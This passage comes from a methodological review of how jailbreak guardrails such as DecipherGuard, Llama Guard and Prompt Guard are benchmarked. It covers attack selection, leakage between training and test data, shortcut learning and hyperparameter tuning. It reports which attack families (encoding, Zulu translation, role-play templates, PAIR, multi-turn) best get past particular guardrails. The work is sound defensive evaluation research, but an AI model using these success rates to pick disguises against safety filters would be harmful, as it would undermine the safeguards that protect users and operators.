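"Prevalence" can also mean different things. In the MLCommons taxonomy, it is how often a mechanism appears in the collected literature. *Guarding the Guardrails* measured it among entries to a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to break a model's safeguards. Neither measures how often customers try an attack on a deployed chatbot. Measuring that would require the operator's logs.

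Convenience matters too, since an attack with working code takes much less work to include than one described only in a paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work with a team of AI agents that turns papers into runnable attacks. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Larger errors in both directions could cancel out in that average, but the system makes lack of programming time a weaker reason for leaving an attack out.

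Other researchers select attacks for their strength. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure that groups similar attacks, measures their ASRs on the target models and keeps effective ones to represent each group. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, similarly tried various settings of each attack on about 15 development prompts and kept those with the highest ASR. They then ran the chosen versions on attack prompts made from a separate set of 264 base prompts. Separate prompts are important because the best of many settings scores highest partly by luck, and reusing the development prompts would inflate the published ASR.

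When researchers select attacks for strength, the average estimates how a system performs against strong versions of known attacks. This is useful to a defender but is weak evidence about typical attempts. This selection can also favour some systems over others. One of the three models used to compare settings was also one of the eight systems later tested, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made that model look more vulnerable than it is.

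### How the mix changes the result

DecipherGuard's lead over untuned Llama Guard depends heavily on the three obfuscation attacks. DecipherGuard blocked 98.74% of prompts in the standard encoding, 84.91% in the letter-shifting cipher and 76.33% in Zulu, an average of 86.7%. Llama Guard blocked 2.55%, 4.84% and 32.73%, an average of 13.4%.

The average for the other seven attacks can be calculated from the overall figures. With equal weights, an average of 94.05% means that DecipherGuard's ten DSRs add up to 940.5. Subtracting the three obfuscation DSRs leaves 680.5, an average of 97.2% across the seven template and code-based attacks. The same calculation gives 76.6% for Llama Guard.

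| Attacks counted | DecipherGuard | Llama Guard | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 94.05% | 57.65% | 36.4 |
| Seven template and code-based | 97.2% | 76.6% | 20.6 |
| Three obfuscation | 86.7% | 13.4% | 73.3 |

If obfuscation attacks make up a share w of the list, the lead is

lead = 73.3w + 20.6(1 − w)

With w = 0.3, as in the study, this gives 36.4 points. If half the attacks were obfuscation, it would give about 47, even though each guardrail would perform the same on every attack. DecipherGuard is ahead in both groups, so it blocks more of these attacks whatever the value of w, but the size of the improvement depends on w.

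The list was also not chosen independently of the defence, since its three obfuscation attacks are exactly the three that the deciphering layer was built to reverse. Adding that layer to Llama Guard, without any fine-tuning, raised the DSR from 57.65% to 76.23%. If the whole gain came from those three attacks, the layer added about 62 points on each of them on average and nothing on the other seven. The measured gain could then have been anywhere from zero to about 62 points, depending on how much of the list those three attacks made up.

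Which attacks look strongest also depends on the system being tested. Encoding almost completely defeats Llama Guard, but Maple and colleagues found it among the weaker attacks on the chatbots in the MLCommons benchmark. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules and two kinds of small textual change all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Encoding may be weaker there because some chatbots cannot decode the request. A guardrail study that includes many encoding attacks may therefore give a lot of weight to prompts that pass the guardrail but don't get an unsafe response from the chatbot.

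The same benchmark mainly measures how much the share of unsafe responses rises when attacks are applied to the base prompts. That rise was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the attacks, base prompts, tested systems and judge had all changed.

A different list of attacks can even reverse the order of two guardrails. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard and a smaller classifier, Prompt Guard, on nine attacks. The table shows their results converted to DSRs.

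| Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 43.7% | 100.0% |
| Optimised suffix | 61.0% | 92.0% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Rewriting by a helper model | 54.0% | 6.0% |
| Automatic variation of templates | 32.0% | 100.0% |
| Splitting the request into parts | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Translation into Bengali | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Multi-turn, prepared in advance | 3.3% | 0.5% |
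| Multi-turn, adapted during the attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 29.6% | 40.3% |

Prompt Guard leads by 10.7 points on average, but only because it blocked everything in two attacks, the prompts collected online and the automatically varied templates. Without those two attacks, Llama Guard leads by 27.3% to 23.2%. The automatically varied templates start from human-written ones, and many online jailbreak prompts are also human-written templates, so the average may count the same strength twice.

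Even with the same list of attacks, the results depend on how they are weighted. The online collection supplied 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 prompts. If each prompt, rather than each attack, has equal weight, Prompt Guard's lead grows to 23 points, with a DSR of 50.3% against 27.3%.

The last two rows of the table show that leaving out multi-turn attacks can hide a guardrail's weakness. GuardReasoner, one of the stronger guardrails that screen prompts, blocked an average of 72% across all nine attacks, but only 26% and 4% for the two multi-turn attacks. If Wang and colleagues had used only single-message attacks, as the DecipherGuard study did, GuardReasoner's average would have been 88%.

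A fixed set of attacks generally overstates how well a guardrail would withstand attackers who study and adapt to it. Three of the nine attacks in the table generated new prompts in response to the system under test, whereas all ten in the DecipherGuard study were fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the guardrail's effectiveness against adaptive obfuscation as unknown.

### One setting or a whole attack family

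Most attacks have settings, so an attack's name does not fully specify it. Beyer and colleagues observe that papers usually report a single combination of settings, typically the one with the highest ASR that the available resources allowed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites a code-based attack whose ASR on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when its inventors changed only the programming language.

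The researchers ran two families of attacks on 100 prompts from HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. In PAIR, a helper model revises the prompt after seeing the target's reply. They combined three sets of instructions for the helper with one, two or three rounds of revision, which made nine settings. Bijection learning teaches the target an invented code by example and then sends the request in that code. For this attack, they varied how many letters the code changed and how many examples they gave, which made 36 settings.

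They propose two measures to accompany the usual ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting stands above the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of base prompts on which at least one setting succeeded:

UC = base prompts broken by at least one setting / all base prompts

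For bijection learning on Mistral 7B, the best setting reached 81% and the mean was 15.9%, so the VSM is (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80. Each of the 100 prompts succeeded under at least one setting, so UC is 100%.

| Attack family and target | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
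| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The last row shows why a defender might want UC. Someone who saw only the best result would think 17 of the 100 prompts were vulnerable on Llama 3.1, when 43 were.

Maple and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that different settings succeed on different prompts, because more settings also mean more attempts. With three rounds on Mistral 7B, the three versions of PAIR succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts. If those successes were independent, at least one version would succeed on 93% of prompts (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31). The observed figure was 88%. Running the best version three times might have done just as well, and that comparison is needed to tell whether the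 gain came from using different settings or from making more attempts. With 36 settings, the judge also has 36 chances to mistake a failure for a success.

VSM has a different weakness, because its mean depends on which settings the researchers list. In six of the 36 settings for bijection learning, the code left every letter unchanged, so the request stayed in plain English. On Mistral 7B, these six had a mean ASR of 65.7% and a best result of 81%, while the other 30 had a mean of 6.0% and a best result of 28%. The VSM is 0.80 over all 36 settings but 0.19 over the six alone. The headline ASR of 81% comes from a version of the attack that encodes nothing, and only a comparison with the plain request would show how much the attack contributed.

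PAIR has a similar problem. Its mean includes settings that stop after one or two rounds, although an attacker who has not yet succeeded has little reason to stop. With only the three-round settings included, the VSM on Mistral 7B falls from 0.43 to 0.14.

Maple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They ask authors to list every setting tested, give the ASR for each and state how they averaged the results, and they accept that nobody can test every setting of a large family. They also want to keep the best ASR, since it shows what a well-informed attacker can do. These are good reporting rules, but they do not make VSMs comparable between papers with different lists. An extra setting can raise UC but never lower it, which makes UC more predictable but also means that a longer list tends to make an attack look more dangerous.

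UC can be adapted to guardrails by measuring the share of base prompts for which at least one disguise gets through. For DecipherGuard, this share is at least about 24%, based on the Zulu results alone. It cannot be much above 59.5%, the sum of the miss rates on all ten attacks, and it would reach that sum only if no base prompt got through in more than one disguise. Narrowing this range would require the results for each prompt, which an average DSR does not include.

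### Setting and reporting the list

Researchers should first define the population of attacks their claim covers. The definition should specify what the attacker can see and change, how many messages and attempts are allowed, and which languages count. For a toll company's chatbot, the population might be all published attacks that a customer could send through the ordinary chat window, in any language the chatbot understands.

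Researchers should then fix the attacks, settings and weights before running anything on the test prompts. They should select attacks by a rule that another team could follow, such as taking at least two from each category of a named taxonomy. They can use development prompts to choose settings if those prompts stay out of the final test. If the defence targets particular attacks, someone who did not design it should choose the list and include attacks of the same type that the designers did not have in mind. If an attack later proves unusable, the researchers should report that in the paper and give the reason.

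Researchers should report a separate DSR for every attack, along with the number of prompts it is based on. The average is still useful if they state the weights, and the lowest DSR should appear beside it because an attacker can choose the method. For an attack with important settings, researchers should also list the settings they tried and report the range of results as well as the average.

Finally, researchers should name the types of attack they left out next to the headline figure, not only in the limitations section. DecipherGuard's result would then read as an average DSR of 94.05% over ten fixed, single-message attacks and 76.33% on the most effective of them, translation into Zulu, with no test of multi-turn attacks, other languages or attacks designed to defeat DecipherGuard itself.

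## Separating training data from test data

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested DecipherGuard on the same ten attack methods. They used different prompts for training and testing to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. A guardrail trained on a test prompt and its answer may have memorized the answer. But prompts with different wording can still share a request, a disguise or a source. How researchers divide their data determines which of these is new to the guardrail, and therefore which claim the result supports.

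| Split | What is new in the test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random by prompt | The pairing of request and attack | The guardrail blocks more prompts like those it trained on |
| Grouped by base prompt | The request | It blocks known attacks on new requests of a similar kind |
| Leave-one-attack-out | The attack method | It blocks attacks it did not train on |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | The source of the prompts | It works on prompts that someone else collected |

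A leave-one-attack-out test may still reuse requests from the training data, and a leave-one-dataset-out test may still reuse attacks from it. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other.

### The same request in training and testing

Yang and colleagues made ten attack prompts from one of their base prompts, a request for help with laundering money. These include a version in Zulu, one inside a role-play and one inside a programming task. Because the researchers split each attack's prompts at random, on average one of the ten versions goes into the fine-tuning set, one into the validation set and eight into the test set. The guardrail might learn from the role-play version that the request is unsafe, and then be tested on the same request in Zulu.

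If the random draw for each attack was independent, the chance that at least one of a test prompt's nine sibling versions went into fine-tuning is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61

On that assumption, DecipherGuard's training data included the requests behind about 9,200 of the 15,000 test prompts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same requests appear in the training and test sets. Researchers can avoid this overlap with a grouped split, in which they divide the base prompts between the two sets before applying the attacks, so that all ten versions of a request stay together.

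Leakage can raise a score considerably. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model to find security flaws in code, using three public datasets, then repeated the training with part of the test set added to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the model flags). The score kept rising almost linearly as more of the test set leaked. Memorisation would produce roughly this pattern, since a model that gets every leaked item right and does no better on the rest improves in proportion to the share leaked.

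These figures do not apply directly to DecipherGuard. Evertz and colleagues leaked exact copies of test items, whereas DecipherGuard was trained on the same requests in a different disguise. This overlap probably helps less per prompt, but it affects 61% of the test prompts instead of 20%.

Yang and colleagues could estimate the effect of the shared requests without any new training. About 5,800 of their test prompts should contain a request that never appeared in fine-tuning. These prompts fell into this group purely by chance, so they should otherwise resemble the other 9,200. If DecipherGuard's DSR is the same in both groups, the shared requests made little difference.

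DecipherGuard's results give some reason to check for overlap between its training and test data. Reversing the standard text encoding recovers the base prompt exactly, and untuned Llama Guard blocked 81.64% of the base prompts. Adding only the decoder should therefore give a DSR of about 82% on encoded prompts, but DecipherGuard reached 98.74%. Fine-tuning presumably accounts for the other 17 points. The model may have become better at recognising harmful requests in general, learned what requests in these four benchmarks look like, or learned these particular requests. A grouped split would rule out the last explanation, and a leave-one-dataset-out test would check whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmarks used in training.

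### Flagging the wrapper instead of the request

Grouping by base prompt does not stop a classifier from learning to detect attack wrappers instead of unsafe requests. In the DecipherGuard study, every prompt with an attack wrapper (a template, a code task or an encoding) is unsafe, and every safe prompt is in plain English. A classifier that ignored the request, blocked every wrapped prompt and allowed everything else would beat DecipherGuard on all three measures, with a DSR of 100%, a FAR of 0% and a perfect combined score. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that a model relies on a feature that happens to match the right answer in its data but is not what the task is about.

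Four kinds of prompt are needed to tell this classifier from one that reads the request.

| Prompt | A classifier that reads the request | A classifier that flags wrappers | Reported for DecipherGuard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a wrapper | Blocks | Blocks | Yes |
| Harmless, plain | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Harmless, in a wrapper | Passes | Blocks | No |
| Harmful, plain | Blocks | Passes | No |

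Yang and colleagues used only the two kinds of prompt on which both classifiers give the same answer, so the low FAR cannot rule out the shortcut. The frozen weights cannot rule it out either, because the weights that LoRA adds may be enough to learn it.

The question is more pressing because, in the paper, fine-tuning on fewer than 200 examples of each attack produced a model that blocked most disguised requests without any help in decoding them. Without the deciphering layer, the fine-tuned model still blocked 92.31% of the test prompts, so its DSRs on the ten attacks add up to 923.1. The seven template and code-based attacks can contribute at most 700 of that, so the three obfuscation attacks must contribute at least 223.1, an average of 74.4% each. Untuned Llama Guard averaged 13.4% on those three.

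The model may have learned to decode the disguised prompts, since language models can decode some disguises. It may also have learned that encoded text is unsafe. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that DecipherGuard relies on a shortcut.

Testing the guardrail on harmless requests in the same wrappers, which the FAR test left out, would expose such a shortcut. Applying the ten attacks to the 2,000 Alpaca prompts would give 20,000 such requests, and the existing guardrail could be run on them without new training. Researchers should report the FAR separately for each wrapper, because blocking harmless requests may be acceptable for some wrappers but not others. For example, a toll company may be happy to block every message that tells its chatbot to ignore its rules, whatever the request inside, but it has much less reason to block an ordinary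 question about an invoice because the customer wrote it in Zulu.

### Holding out an attack method

A company also needs to know how its guardrail handles an attack method it was not trained on. A leave-one-attack-out test of DecipherGuard would fine-tune the model on nine attacks, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each attack had been left out once. Yang and colleagues say they did not run this test. At 58 minutes per fine-tuning run, ten runs would take under ten hours, and five repetitions of the whole test would take about two days.

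Removing any of the three obfuscation attacks from the fine-tuning data would not be enough to make it an unseen attack, because the deciphering layer would still reverse it. To treat Zulu as unseen, researchers would also have to switch off the Zulu translator. Two of the five templates ask the chatbot to play an unrestricted character, so training on one and testing on the other is a weak test of performance on new attacks. Leaving out a whole category, such as all the templates, is a stricter test.

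*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by much of the same team, provides some evidence on unseen attacks. A preliminary test ran Llama Guard on 100 plain unsafe prompts and three disguised versions of each. It blocked 72% of the plain prompts, but its DSR fell to 50% for a template that splits the request into pieces, 20% for a code-based attack and 12% for the standard encoding. With 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, too small to explain the drops.

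The test does not show how much of each drop comes from unfamiliarity, because encoded text, for example, may be hard for a guardrail to classify even after training on it. A leave-one-attack-out test separates unfamiliarity from difficulty by training the same guardrail with and without examples of an attack, then comparing the results on that attack.

The main experiment in *AdaptiveGuard* makes part of this comparison on a different guardrail. AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, and keeps learning from attacks it detects as unusual. Yang and colleagues gave it examples of one attack at a time and measured its DSR on 50 other prompts from the same attack. It reached its best DSR after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt. Every attack prompt came from a different base prompt, so shared requests cannot explain the improvement.

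Learning from two examples is useful if the guardrail has learned to recognise harm inside the disguise, but two examples may also be enough to learn what a template looks like. One copy of AdaptiveGuard, trained on all the examples set aside for each attack (about 50 per attack), blocked every test prompt in the standard encoding. It seems unlikely that such a small model learned to decode the text from 50 examples. Yang and colleagues used plain prompts to check that AdaptiveGuard still handled ordinary messages, so their check would not show whether it now blocks harmless encoded ones.

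Researchers can also hold out attacks when they set a guardrail's blocking threshold. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, describe a method that scores a conversation after each turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. They choose the threshold on a calibration set of *n* malicious conversations so that it stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks they want to stop. With n = 60 and γ = 0.9, it must stop at least 55. The method then has at least a 90% probability of stopping a new attack in time, provided that the calibration conversations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but a newly invented attack may not.

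To see what happens when the condition fails, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee still held in most cases but failed in some, such as when the scores came from LlamaPromptGuard 2, a small classifier. This test is weaker than a full leave-one-attack-out test because the three strategies were new only to the threshold. The classifiers that produced the scores may have been trained on similar attacks. Zhang and colleagues also held out only one set of three strategies, and another set might have given a different result.

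### Holding out a dataset

Prompts from one dataset tend to share a format, length and style, and a classifier can learn these along with the signs of an attack. The problem is worst when a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, because the classifier can then label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results. The study combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system processes. The harmless samples ranged from everyday instructions to business emails. Fomin ran each sample through a language model and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers the model computed internally.

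The main measure was the AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every malicious prompt above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

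Fomin first used standard five-fold cross-validation, which divides the samples into five random parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then merged two datasets that used the same password task and held out one dataset at a time, and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means that the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that the classifier put in the wrong order rose from about 4 in every 1,000 to about 88 in every 1,000.

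Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models. Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 on all four, and the gap ranged from 8.0 points on the largest, Gemma 3 27B, to 16.5 points on the smallest, Qwen 3.5 2B.

A dataset's official test set comes from the same source as its training set, so using it does not solve the problem. For the six datasets with official test sets, the table compares the classifier's accuracy on those test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

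| Dataset | Content | Official test set | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
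| SafeGuard | Manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row shows that false alarms are affected too. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when it had trained on others from the same collection and 17.4% when it had not. Researchers who hold out only malicious datasets would miss this increase.

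The probe's input certainly contained enough information to identify the source. A separate classifier named the dataset that a sample came from with 89.1% accuracy, or 96.6% when Fomin first broke the model's internal numbers into features that are easier to interpret. To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each one's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight when dataset *i* was absent, w₋ᵢ:

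retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama met this criterion. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%.

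Fomin then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed overall performance on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier to hide which dataset a sample came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the data that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
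| Weighting samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features, on Gemma | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came near to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions made performance worse, whereas removing 16 random ones barely changed it. This suggests some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, so a researcher cannot simply remove it. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and better versions might do more.

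Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. The gap is well supported, since it appeared on all four models. A gap of 12.5 points of accuracy also remained on five datasets that each mixed malicious and harmless samples, so the gap does not come only from datasets that are all malicious or all harmless.

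A test on a held-out dataset can still be too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin held out both collections of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The same concern applies to DecipherGuard, because two of its four benchmarks are based on company usage policies. Exact duplicates across datasets also make the test easier. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of samples also appeared in another dataset, although all of these were harmless.

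Fomin's probes are much simpler than a fine-tuned guardrail, but a model fine-tuned with LoRA has the same weakness. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from nine public sources and fine-tuned Gemma 2B to detect attacks. With a random split, it caught 97.1% of the malicious test prompts. When they trained it on four sources and tested it on the other five, it caught 66.5%. The F1 score fell from 0.974 to 0.795, but the second score is hard to interpret because 97% of the held-out prompts were malicious, and a classifier that flags every prompt would score 0.985.

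Two of the held-out sources were again AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist mostly of plain harmful requests, while the training sources included many jailbreak templates. A classifier that had learned to detect these templates would miss plain requests, although the change in subject matter and style could also explain the fall.

Majhi and colleagues also trained Gemma on the random mixture of all nine sources and tested it on the same five-source test set. Its F1 score rose to 0.997. Their description of the split implies that about 70% of those test prompts were also in the training data, so the score mostly reflects leakage and familiar sources.

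### Testing on newly written prompts

Researchers control which prompts they use for fine-tuning, but they often do not know what data the original guardrail was trained on. If its developers trained it on a public benchmark, that benchmark is still training data even when researchers leave it out of fine-tuning.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written to keep test data separate from training data. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points.

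The two sets differ in their mix of safe and unsafe prompts, which affects accuracy. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. But this difference in mix cannot explain most of Qwen3Guard's accuracy gap. Even if all 117 of its errors on the public prompts were missed attacks, it would have caught 85% of the 800 harmful ones. It caught at most 36% of the 135 harmful new prompts, which is at least 49 points lower.

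Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but the study does not show this. The new prompts also differed in style. More than half presented the harmful request as research or business work, and requests framed this way may be hard for any guardrail to recognise. Testing new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity.

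Evertz and colleagues asked seven language models to complete 100 change descriptions and 100 functions from a dataset of code flaws in well-known public projects. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. The models may still have been trained on the data, but the result shows that public availability is weak evidence of contamination. The researchers recommend using test data created after the model's training cut-off where possible, and checking for memorisation where it is not.

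Young also argues that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalise. The gap between a guardrail's accuracy on old and new prompts is a poor measure of this on its own, because a guardrail that does equally badly on both has no gap. A company choosing a guardrail also needs to know its accuracy on the new prompts.

### Combining the splits

One design can separate the effects of new requests, new attacks and new datasets. For DecipherGuard, researchers would first remove duplicates and set aside some base prompts from each of the four benchmarks. They would then fine-tune the model on nine attacks applied to the remaining base prompts of three benchmarks, and measure its DSR on four groups of prompts:

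- known attacks on the base prompts set aside from the three training benchmarks
- the held-out attack on those same base prompts
- known attacks on the fourth benchmark
- the held-out attack on the fourth benchmark

None of the requests in these groups appeared in the fine-tuning data, so overlap with that data cannot raise any of the four DSRs. Comparing the first group with the second shows how much a new attack lowers the DSR, and comparing it with the third shows how much a new benchmark does. The last group is closest to what a deployed guardrail faces when someone invents an attack and uses it for a request that no benchmark contains. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would give a FAR for each attack, both known and held out.

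Covering every pairing of ten attacks and four benchmarks takes 40 fine-tuning runs, or about 39 hours. Researchers who lack the compute to do that for a larger model could hold out one attack from each category and one benchmark at a time, which would take 12 runs for DecipherGuard.

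## Setting hyperparameters and giving baselines a fair chance

Each of those fine-tuning runs would need a learning rate, a rank and several other settings, and the values chosen might change the DSR. Yang and colleagues published the values they used, but not how they chose them or how DecipherGuard performs with different ones.

A result is sensitive to a setting if changing the setting changes the result. A comparison of two guardrails is confounded if the researchers trained or tuned only one of them. The more sensitive the results are to the settings, the more a lack of tuning can disadvantage the other guardrail.

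### What each setting does

| Setting | What it controls | DecipherGuard's value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the trained weights | 0.0001, constant |
| Rank (r) | The size of the matrices that LoRA adds | 8 |
| Alpha (α) | How strongly the added matrices count | 32 |
| Dropout | The share of the added matrices' inputs that training randomly sets to zero, to discourage memorisation | 0.1 |
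| Batch size | The number of prompts behind each update | 1 |
| Epochs | The number of passes through the training data | Not stated |
| Decision threshold | The score at which the guardrail blocks a prompt | None; the most probable word decides |
| Chat template | The instructions and markers placed around the prompt | Llama Guard's own |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | Not stated |
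| Model version | Which trained weights the experiment starts from | Llama Guard 3 8B |

The learning rate usually matters most, and a one-weight example shows why. Near its best value, a weight that is off by x adds roughly λx²/2 to the training error, where λ is the curvature, or how steeply the error rises on either side. Each update subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, λx:

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

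If the learning rate η is above 2/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss, every update overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. If η is far below 1/λ, the weight has hardly moved by the time training ends. The right learning rate therefore depends on the curvature, which differs between models and between training methods.

Alpha and rank work together. The version of the LoRA formula given earlier leaves out a scaling factor that the standard method includes:

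W_new = W_pretrained + (α/r)AB

With α = 32 and r = 8, the scaling factor α/r is 4. Doubling the rank without changing alpha would halve it to 2, so a researcher who wants to test rank alone has to raise alpha in proportion. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang et al.) uses the same learning rate but sets both rank and alpha to 32, which gives a factor of 1. Some researchers divide alpha by the square root of the rank instead, so copying alpha from another paper can produce a very different factor.

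Yang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 because their graphics cards lacked the memory for more. The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics problems and found that the best rate for LoRA rose from 0.0002 with 16 examples per batch to about 0.0011 with 128. Trying a new batch size at the old learning rate is therefore not a fair test of the batch size.

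### How one learning rate can decide a comparison

Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results for a single learning rate. They then compared nine of these versions with plain LoRA over a wide range of learning rates. The table shows part of their results for PiSSA, a version that starts its added matrices from the strongest components of the original weights. Each number is the average accuracy over three runs on mathematics problems, with 64 examples per batch.

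| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | PiSSA by 4.6 points |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | PiSSA by 3.1 points |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | LoRA by 1.4 points |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | LoRA by 4.3 points |

A paper that used only the lowest of these rates would report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half, and one that used only the highest would report that PiSSA lowers it. At their best rates, the two methods are 0.2 points apart, less than the variation between runs. Across the models and tasks in the main comparison, the gap between the best and worst methods was under two points once each method's rate was tuned separately. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar pattern. At a very low rate, one variant beat plain LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics, but over the full range of rates plain LoRA reached a higher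 peak than most variants.

Comparing methods at default settings can be reasonable, because many users never tune anything and a method that tolerates poor settings is useful to them. But this argument supports a claim about convenience, and readers need results at several settings to check that claim.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with 400 million parameters to label prompts safe or unsafe, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points. One model was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once and outputs a label. When the researchers used the same search to choose both learning rates for this model, the two methods became equivalent, within a margin fixed before the runs. They did not repeat the search on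 the other model, a decoder, which generates text as Llama Guard does, so the gap on that model may also come from the learning rates.

### The DecipherGuard ablation

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard with the deciphering layer, with fine-tuning, with both and with neither. They did not report the FARs of the two partial versions, but these can be calculated from the combined score and the DSR: 1 − FAR = (combined score)² / DSR.

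| Version | DSR | Combined score | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, untuned | 57.65% | 75.9% | 0.13% |
| With the deciphering layer only | 76.23% | 87.3% | about 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning only | 92.31% | 95.6% | about 0.9% |
| With both (DecipherGuard) | 94.05% | 96.4% | 1.12% |

The deciphering layer adds 18.58 points to the DSR of the untuned guardrail but only 1.74 points to that of the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning adds 34.66 points without the layer and 17.82 with it. The separate gains sum to 53.24 points, but the full system gains only 36.40 because the gains from the two components overlap by 16.84 points.

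The gain shrinks partly because the fine-tuned guardrail missed only 7.69% of attack prompts, so no addition could have gained more than 7.69 points. The layer removes 44% of the remaining misses without fine-tuning and 23% with it, which is still a clear drop, but a smaller one than the fall from 18.58 to 1.74 points suggests.

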